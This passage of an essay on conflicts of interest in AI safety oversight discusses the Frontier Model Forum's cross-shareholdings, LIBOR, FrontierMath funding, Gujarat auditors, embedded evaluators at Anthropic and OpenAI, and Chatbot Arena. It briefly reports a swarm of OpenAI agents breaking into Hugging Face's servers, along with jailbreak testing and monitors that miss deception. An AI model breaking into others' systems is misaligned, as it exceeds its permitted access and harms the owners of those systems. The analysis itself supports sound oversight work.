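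Suppose the intermediary must telephone members about any jailbreak that attackers could easily use, and put the rest in a Friday bulletin. On Monday it receives a report of a jailbreak in a model that developer A, which pays half the intermediary's budget, will launch on Thursday. An employee who decides that the jailbreak takes some skill can hold the report until Friday, and no auditor could prove that decision wrong. The same employee might have telephoned everyone within hours if the model had been developer C's.

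### Where the pressure comes from

Research on credit-rating agencies gives some evidence about the influence of large payers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

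Equal fees don't remove the pressure, because some members contribute more information than others. In the earlier example, B and C would each lose access to 10 attacks if A left the pool, but A and B would lose only one each if C left. An intermediary worried about its exchange will therefore try harder to avoid offending A than to avoid offending C.

All six of the Frontier Model Forum's directors work for member companies, where their managers have a say in their pay and promotion. A director in this position can help an employer without voting dishonestly, for instance by asking for another round of review of a ruling the employer dislikes.

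Staff may hope for a better-paid job at a member company, and few would want a future employer to remember them for delaying a launch. People in this field often change jobs. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) reports that one co-founder of the research group left to start Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and that another left with three colleagues to start a company making data for automating work. Neither move was improper, but an intermediary should expect its own staff to make similar moves.

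Staff may also own shares in the developers. Anyone who joins from OpenAI or Anthropic probably brings some. Now that the public can trade Anthropic's shares, a dishonest employee could profit by trading on a confidential report of a serious flaw in its model.

All of these are actual conflicts, whether or not the person gives in to them. A conflict is merely apparent when outsiders could reasonably suspect a stake that the person doesn't have. For example, OpenAI may still suspect a screener of favoring Google even if the screener left Google five years ago and has sold every share.

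An apparent conflict of interest can end cooperation too, because members act on what they believe about the intermediary. Suppose a member gains 5 a year from an honest intermediary and would lose 20 a year to a biased one. The member is better off leaving if it thinks the chance of bias is above 20%. If it thinks the chance is 25%, its expected result from staying is 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 20 = −1.25 a year, so it leaves even if the intermediary is honest, and honest rulings that nobody can see won't change its estimate.

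### Developers that own parts of each other

So far A, B and C have been separate companies, but some real developers own shares in a competitor. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the offering.

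Microsoft's larger stake is in OpenAI. It held about 27% after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but that share has probably fallen because OpenAI has since raised a great deal of money from others. One new investor, Amazon, agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion.

| Forum member | Known interest in another member |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, and an investment in OpenAI |
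| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and shares in Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | None reported |

Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a special share. The stakes therefore give the two companies a financial interest in how Anthropic performs, but no formal power over it. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but a cap currently limits conversion.

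The companies' commercial ties may matter as much as their shareholdings. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the minimum at $269 billion with Microsoft included. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. An intermediary that persuaded Anthropic to postpone a model might therefore put funding from Google, a competitor, at risk.

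Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned roughly 44% of its revenue from sales on the three companies' cloud marketplaces. Through those sales, the cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned that they may also learn about its operations. A company that rents computers to Anthropic may therefore still recognize it in a report that omits its name.

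### What the stakes do to a vote of six

Suppose the Forum's board has to decide whether Anthropic reported a flaw too late, and each of the six members has one vote. Anthropic and the three members that own shares in it have four votes, a majority. If Anthropic stands aside, its shareholders still have three of the remaining five votes. If they stand aside too, only Meta and OpenAI are left, and both compete with Anthropic. In a dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI, only Meta would have no stake in either side.

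Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic but also sell competing models, so they won't always side with it. Suppose a ruling would be worth $100 million to Anthropic. If all of that came from customers Google would otherwise have had, Google would lose $100 million and get back $13.4 million through its 13.4% stake, so it would vote against Anthropic. If it all came from OpenAI's customers, Google would gain $13.4 million and lose nothing. Google comes out ahead whenever less than 13.4% of Anthropic's gain is at Google's expense. A stake is therefore most likely to sway its owner in disputes between other companies, where the owner would otherwise be neutral.

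Some evidence suggests that an investor's financial stake doesn't always determine how it acts. Amazon was already a major investor in Anthropic when Amazon researchers found the Fable jailbreak in June 2026, and the matter still reached the White House, which harmed Anthropic considerably. But Amazon may have had several reasons for what it did, and a single case can't show how its director would vote.

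Cross-shareholdings can even help an exchange. In the earlier model of security findings, a member that lost 90% of its rival's gain of 10 ended up 1 worse off by sharing. If the member owns 13.4% of the rival, it recovers 1.34 and ends up 0.34 better off. On those numbers, Google would share with Anthropic but not with Meta, and Anthropic, which owns no part of Google, still wouldn't share with Google. The stakes make some members more willing to share with particular rivals but don't change the other members' incentives, so an intermediary can't count on them to support an exchange among all six.

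### The banks' association that ran LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, measured roughly what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. By 2012, contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it, including mortgages and derivatives. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' own lobby group, had run it since 1986.

Each working day, every bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The BBA's agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. This limits a lying bank's influence on the average but does not eliminate it. Suppose eight banks submit 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.07%. The middle four average 3.035%. If the bank that honestly submitted 3.05% submits 2.95% instead, the agent discards that figure, but 3.01% moves into the middle group and the average falls to 3.025%. For a trader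 with a $10 billion position over three months, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

Traders at Barclays asked the colleagues who submitted its estimates to shift them, at least 173 times for the dollar rate alone. Some of the requests came from traders at other banks. During the financial crisis, Barclays also submitted low figures because the BBA published each bank's estimate, and a high one suggested that the bank was in trouble. In June 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million, and several other banks later paid more.

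This could happen without the BBA falsifying anything, because it only had to apply its formula to the figures it received. Even some of the submissions may have been within the rules. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't proved that the bank's estimates were false. The BBA asked what rate a bank *could* borrow at, and more than one answer could be true.

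The association had also received warnings. In June 2008 Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sent the governor of the Bank of England a list of suggested reforms, which the Bank passed on to the BBA. The BBA reviewed LIBOR that year but changed little. Stricter rules would have burdened its member banks.

After the Barclays fine, the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior financial regulator, to examine LIBOR. The Wheatley Review of September 2012 found that the BBA could not credibly oversee banks while also lobbying for them. It also found that the banks' estimates relied too heavily on judgement, and that neither submitting them nor running the benchmark was regulated. Wheatley recommended keeping LIBOR but taking it away from the BBA. He said that banks should base their estimates on real transactions where they could, and that the administrator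 should cut the number of published rates from 150 to 20. He also recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's submissions, so that a bank in difficulty would have less reason to lie.

An independent committee ran a tender for a new LIBOR administrator, and in July 2013 it chose NYSE Euronext, which ran stock and futures exchanges. By the time the new administrator took over in early 2014, another exchange group, ICE, had bought NYSE Euronext. The change removed the lobby group but introduced a different interest, because exchanges earn fees from trading in futures tied to such rates. The new administrator also couldn't fix LIBOR's main problem, that there was too little real lending between banks to measure. Most LIBOR rates ended in 2021, and the panel for the main dollar rates stopped in June 2023.

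An AI association that published safety scores based on its members' own incident counts would have much the same weakness as the BBA. Moving the scores to an independent body would help, but if the counts still depended on judgement, it would be averaging the same doubtful numbers.

### Who owned the mathematics test

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it uses to measure AI models. A test like this fills part of a broker's role because it lets the public compare rival models. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, when the previous best was 2.0%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

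More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They didn't know OpenAI was involved, according to an online post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Fortune (2025) reported that after a contractor complained publicly, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure.

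Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch requested this before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was paying, and Epoch conceded that it should have told all of them.

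Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. An OpenAI employee said the company hadn't used the data at all to guide the development of o3. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that the 50 held-back problems were a weak safeguard because OpenAI would own and see the questions. That objection is fair, since a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them.

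The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The drop from OpenAI's 25% in December doesn't show that the company cheated. OpenAI had released a different version of the model from the one it tested in December, it may have let the earlier one compute for longer, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. But a rival couldn't tell how much of the gap came from these differences and how much from OpenAI's access.

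No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but in June 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them, tell all contributors who was paying, and name the funders when it released a test.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, and links to a statement of the conflict. It also reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026. Errors are likely in such difficult material and may have had nothing to do with the funding. But Epoch couldn't show most of the problems to OpenAI's competitors without permission, so the competitors, who had the strongest reason to look for errors,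 never saw them.

### Auditors in Gujarat who stopped lying

These two failures show what can go wrong but not which remedy works. The best evidence on remedies comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with the state's pollution regulator.

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. The rules required auditors to be qualified and to renew a certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off any firm that cheated. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

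The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
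4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, which the auditors of those plants didn't expect. The auditors had reported 7% of the plants as over the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

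| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Chance |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Share of readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But even under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were suspiciously close to the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

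About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the four economists belong, describes this as a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. In the original figures, nearly all of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

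The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose, probably because of how the regulator enforced those limits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the plants expected the regulator to act on the reports.

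The trial tested all the parts together, so it can't show which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, better-paid auditors could take the money and still report inaccurately, and without random assignment, auditors would still try to please the plants that might rehire them. They also caution that two years may be too short to see whether the checkers would start to collude with the auditors. Gujarat was persuaded to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice.

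### What an AI intermediary could copy

Pooled fees are the easiest part to copy. Each member would pay into a common fund under a published formula, and the fund would pay the screeners, testers and auditor. Members should also commit for several years. If each member owes $2 million a year for three years, one that leaves after the first year still owes $4 million, and the intermediary has two years to replace the income. A member's threat to leave would then mostly be a threat to stop sharing information, which fees can't prevent.

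The pool's manager needs to be independent too. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research on AI safety, collected about $12 million from four developers and several philanthropic donors, and the non-profit Meridian Institute ran it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Frontier Model Forum took over, so an association of developers now manages money for research that may reflect badly on its members. Philanthropic money doesn't guarantee independence from developers either, since one of the fund's donors, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

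Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient tester. Even if only a few teams are qualified, a developer that can't choose among them would still lose most of its leverage. Assignments should probably last longer than in Gujarat, since a team may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated audits.

Checking 20% of cases worked when auditors filed thousands of readings, but an AI intermediary might make only 30 contested rulings a year. If a screener slants three of them, a 20% sample has only about a 49% chance of including at least one. Checking half raises that chance to about 88%. A second team can rerun a jailbreak or a safety test, but it can't measure whether a report deserved a phone call or a bulletin. Paying for accuracy has the same limit, so it suits testers better than screeners.

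Recusal alone would leave too few directors to vote, as the Anthropic example showed. The alternative is a board with a majority of directors from outside the industry. If each of the six members keeps its seat, the board would need seven outside directors, and a board of thirteen is likely to be slow. A board of seven might have four outside directors and three whom the members elect together.

Members would then argue over the three seats. A rule that no director's company may own part of another director's company would still allow Amazon, Google and Microsoft to take all three, even though they each own part of Anthropic. If the rule also counted shared holdings, every permitted group of three would include both Meta and OpenAI, and the other four members would probably not agree to that. It seems better to let members elect whom they like and make sure the three directors can't win a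 vote alone.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business from more auditing, but these rules would mostly restrict their own employers.

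Waiting periods are expensive if staff are paid fairly for them. If four employees a year left an intermediary for jobs in the industry, and it paid each of them $300,000 to stay out for twelve months, it would spend $1.2 million, or 40% of the Forum's 2025 revenue. Without that pay, good people may refuse to join. Rules on shareholdings cost less. Staff could keep broad index funds, which spread their interest across several developers, but would have to sell individual holdings. Anthropic's shares are easy to sell now that they trade publicly, but people with shares in a private company may have to wait for a chance to sell.

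### The case for people with an interest

One objection to requiring independence is that independent people may not know enough, because the companies that build frontier models hold the models and much of the expertise on them. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it settled on OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. If Epoch had insisted on complete independence, the test might have been worse or never have existed.

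How much this matters depends on how often the experts have a stake in the answer. Suppose a member's engineer judges technical questions correctly 90% of the time when the employer has no interest in the answer. When the employer does have an interest, the engineer always picks the answer that suits the employer, which is right half the time. An outsider is right 75% of the time whoever benefits. The engineer is the better judge as long as the employer has an interest in fewer than 37.5% of cases. That is probably true for routine bug reports, but it is not true for disputed rulings about Anthropic, because four of the six members have a financial interest in the outcome.

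The intermediary could therefore let members' engineers explain the evidence and answer questions, then have them leave before the outsiders decide. In Gujarat, the colleges that checked the readings knew how to measure pollution but could never be hired to audit the plants in the trial. University groups and national laboratories might do similar work on AI, if they can recruit people who understand the newest models.

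Expertise is of little use without access, however, and the developers control access. An independent director who sees only what the members choose to send can't tell whether a report is missing. The contract that commits the members to pay would also have to give independent directors the right to inspect records and test models, before anyone knows whose model will be disputed first.

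## Evaluators and government agencies that see inside several rivals

Outside evaluators and government testers already have some of the access that independent directors would need. They learn developers' secrets by testing models, often before release, and several work with more than one frontier developer at a time. Most have promised to keep those secrets, so a tester that finds a danger at one company may not be free to warn another.

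### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers can also test each other's models directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and both published results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

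Neither company came out clearly ahead. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of OpenAI's factual questions when they were unsure, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. The Claude models were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found o3 better behaved than Claude Opus 4 on most of its measures, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users who asked about drugs or biological weapons. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, said comparing results helps because no single team can think of every useful test.

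Both companies offered only released models and withheld the training data and plans that a competitor would most like to see. A determined customer could have discovered much of what they published, though the safeguards would have made it take longer. Each company could also embarrass the other, so both had a reason to test fairly.

That balance is harder to maintain in a larger group, where a small developer would have less power to answer an unfair report. Direct testing also depends on the companies continuing to cooperate. In August 2025 Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, but said it would keep access open for safety testing.

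### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, had started work. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

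On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms for all four.

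| Evaluator | Scale | Main access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like, with internal tools | Anthropic may require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential details and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | As for METR, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
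| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal model | As for METR, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of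 work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The critics are right that this falls short of what Altman promised. But narrow access helps protect a company's secrets, because an evaluator can't pass to a rival what it never saw. The drawback is that an evaluator who sees only selected records may not notice that an important one is missing. Transluce's partial answer is to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

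OpenAI can also influence when findings appear. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a working attack, but less so when it finds that OpenAI's tests are poor, since readers can't use that finding to attack anyone and the delay might push the report past a product launch.

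OpenAI is not allowed to demand that Apollo cut a finding just because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI makes the first decision about what is confidential. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, only two of the foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of the two, Zico Kolter, chaired the committee when OpenAI restructured in 2025. So the committee may be more independent than the board as a whole, but it still belongs to one party to the dispute.

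### Evidence that only the evaluator can see

METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could publish only some of it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe roughly what kinds of evidence were missing.

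A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. The letter summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, though with substantial uncertainty. White also concedes that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

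On competitive grounds, these redactions look like a proper use of an information boundary, because a rival that read exactly how Anthropic speeds up its research could copy it. But a company would also give that reason if the evidence were embarrassing, and a reader who sees only the redacted version can't tell the difference. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could read the full version and report whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would take a few weeks and reveal nothing more to rivals.

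Redaction hasn't kept METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement is fairly mild, though it concerns a threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

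### One evaluator inside two rivals

METR's staff have read material that Anthropic says would help other developers, and METR is also preparing to work inside OpenAI. METR's published confidentiality rules are the main protection against staff carrying knowledge between the two companies.

In February, METR (2026) described its confidentiality rules, which sort information into six levels. An unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. New employees practise protecting confidential information through mock questioning. Under the rules, staff should also avoid confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to a model, because someone who hears enough denials can work out which one it does have.

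These rules deal mostly with careless talk and unauthorised access. The description includes no ban on one person evaluating two developers' models, even one after the other. Such a person could obey every rule and still reveal something by asking an OpenAI engineer, "Have you tried filtering the data before this stage?" The engineer would learn that the question was worth asking. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which should help if they keep people from moving quickly between rivals.

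Complete separation would be difficult at METR's present size. Its website lists 27 technical staff apart from its leaders, and it has worked with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A separate team of six for each developer would require 30 people. METR could separate the teams working with two companies, but it would still need someone to supervise both teams, and that person would know both companies' results.

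Thieves can also steal secrets from an honest evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. In May, the attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake, but they failed, and METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

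Secrecy creates a different problem when the evaluator knows something that another developer urgently needs. Suppose METR works with developers A and B. It finds that a monitor at A misses a certain kind of deception, and B is about to rely on a monitor of the same design. Telling B would break METR's promise to A, but METR could run the same test at B without disclosing A's result. Most developers could probably accept this for safety flaws, especially since each would benefit in turn. They should agree to it in advance, because the choice of test may hint at what METR found at A, and an evaluator that decides alone that a hint is harmless is changing the limits on what it may share.

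METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a more formal method. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval for what METR could disclose, and then published a report covering all of them. This comes close to what an honest broker would do, but each company could keep embarrassing facts about itself out of the public report, and waiting for approval would slow down a warning.

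### Who pays the evaluators, and who owns them

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free computing on their models. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could probably survive losing one developer's goodwill. Access to a developer such as Anthropic would be harder to replace, because only that developer can grant it.

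Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent at all. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, some of whom work in the same research centre. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to stand aside. The argument about Anthropic's power to end access seems stronger than the one about friendships. A METR employee with friends at both OpenAI and Anthropic may have no reason to favour either, but any evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company it evaluates. A three-year contract that the company could end only for a serious breach would weaken that reason.

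The other evaluators' commercial interests vary. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so a developer could be both its customer and the subject of its evaluations. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing, devices and workspace.

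Goodfire has the most complicated ties. Anthropic took part in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. Unless Anthropic has since sold its shares, it partly owns a company that now studies the inner workings of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rule says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. It doesn't cover an evaluator partly owned by a competitor of that company, though such ownership is the more obvious threat to secrets.

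OpenAI presumably knows about the investment, and may have judged that a small shareholder cannot extract confidential results. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. If so, outsiders should give little weight to a favourable report from Goodfire, though its work may still make OpenAI's models safer.

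### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

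The researchers disagree. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with people at other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

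OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it meant, and outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher whose job is to brief an evaluator can still send it something that company policy forbids. Neither account suggests that METR passed anything to a competitor.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Employees on the approved list in Apollo's agreement might feel reassured, because OpenAI has permitted them to talk. Everyone else now has more reason to keep quiet, including anyone who has noticed a problem that the approved employees missed.

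A written safe harbour would help more. The company could promise not to punish an employee for telling an embedded evaluator anything relevant to safety, and the evaluator would be responsible for keeping it confidential. American pilots got similar protection when they began reporting their mistakes to NASA. The promise shouldn't cover conversations with other developers, which were part of Balesni's work, because a competitor has no duty to keep OpenAI's secrets. If an employee wanted to send a document to another developer, a screener outside the company could confirm that it was safe to send, so the employee wouldn't bear the risk of being wrong.

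### A shared evaluator that gave some developers more

Embedded evaluation is too new to show whether evaluators treat rivals equally. The best measurements of this come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Developers advertise good scores, and the users' questions and votes are also useful for training.

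*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10. The paper says most developers didn't know this was possible.

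The data were also unequally distributed. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%, or about 0.36% each. To test how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one small model with different amounts of it. The version with none won 23.5% of its comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, while the version whose training mixture was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The study's much-quoted gain of "up to 112%" is the relative increase between these two win rates.

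LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of this. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that those who chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. It pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the 112% wasn't a gain on Chatbot Arena itself. It also said that published scores are based on fresh votes, which would correct for a version's lucky results in private testing.

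The last reply is right about luck, but a developer that tests many versions can also gain a lasting advantage over a developer that tests just one. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score by about 10 points in either direction. The top scorer will appear roughly 15 points better than it is, and new votes will remove that lead. But if the versions really differ by about 10 points in how much voters like them, the best will be about 15 points above average, and new votes won't remove that lead.

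The real gain from choosing the best of several versions is uncertain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten raised the top score by about 100 points, but the simulation assumed that the versions differ widely. When they submitted two slightly different versions of a real model, the scores were 38 points apart, and two identical copies differed by 17. Fresh votes can't help if a developer publishes the score of one version and releases another. In April 2025, an experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta had misread its policy, which LMArena then changed.

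Many of the researchers who wrote the study worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that did well, so they had an interest too. Their counts of private versions and data are still fairly convincing, because LMArena mostly disputed how to interpret them. LMArena could have favoured Meta or Google without meaning to, because large developers submit more models and attract more users, and an evaluator that responds to demand will serve them best. An AI intermediary could limit each developer to the same number of private tests, or publish how many each one used.

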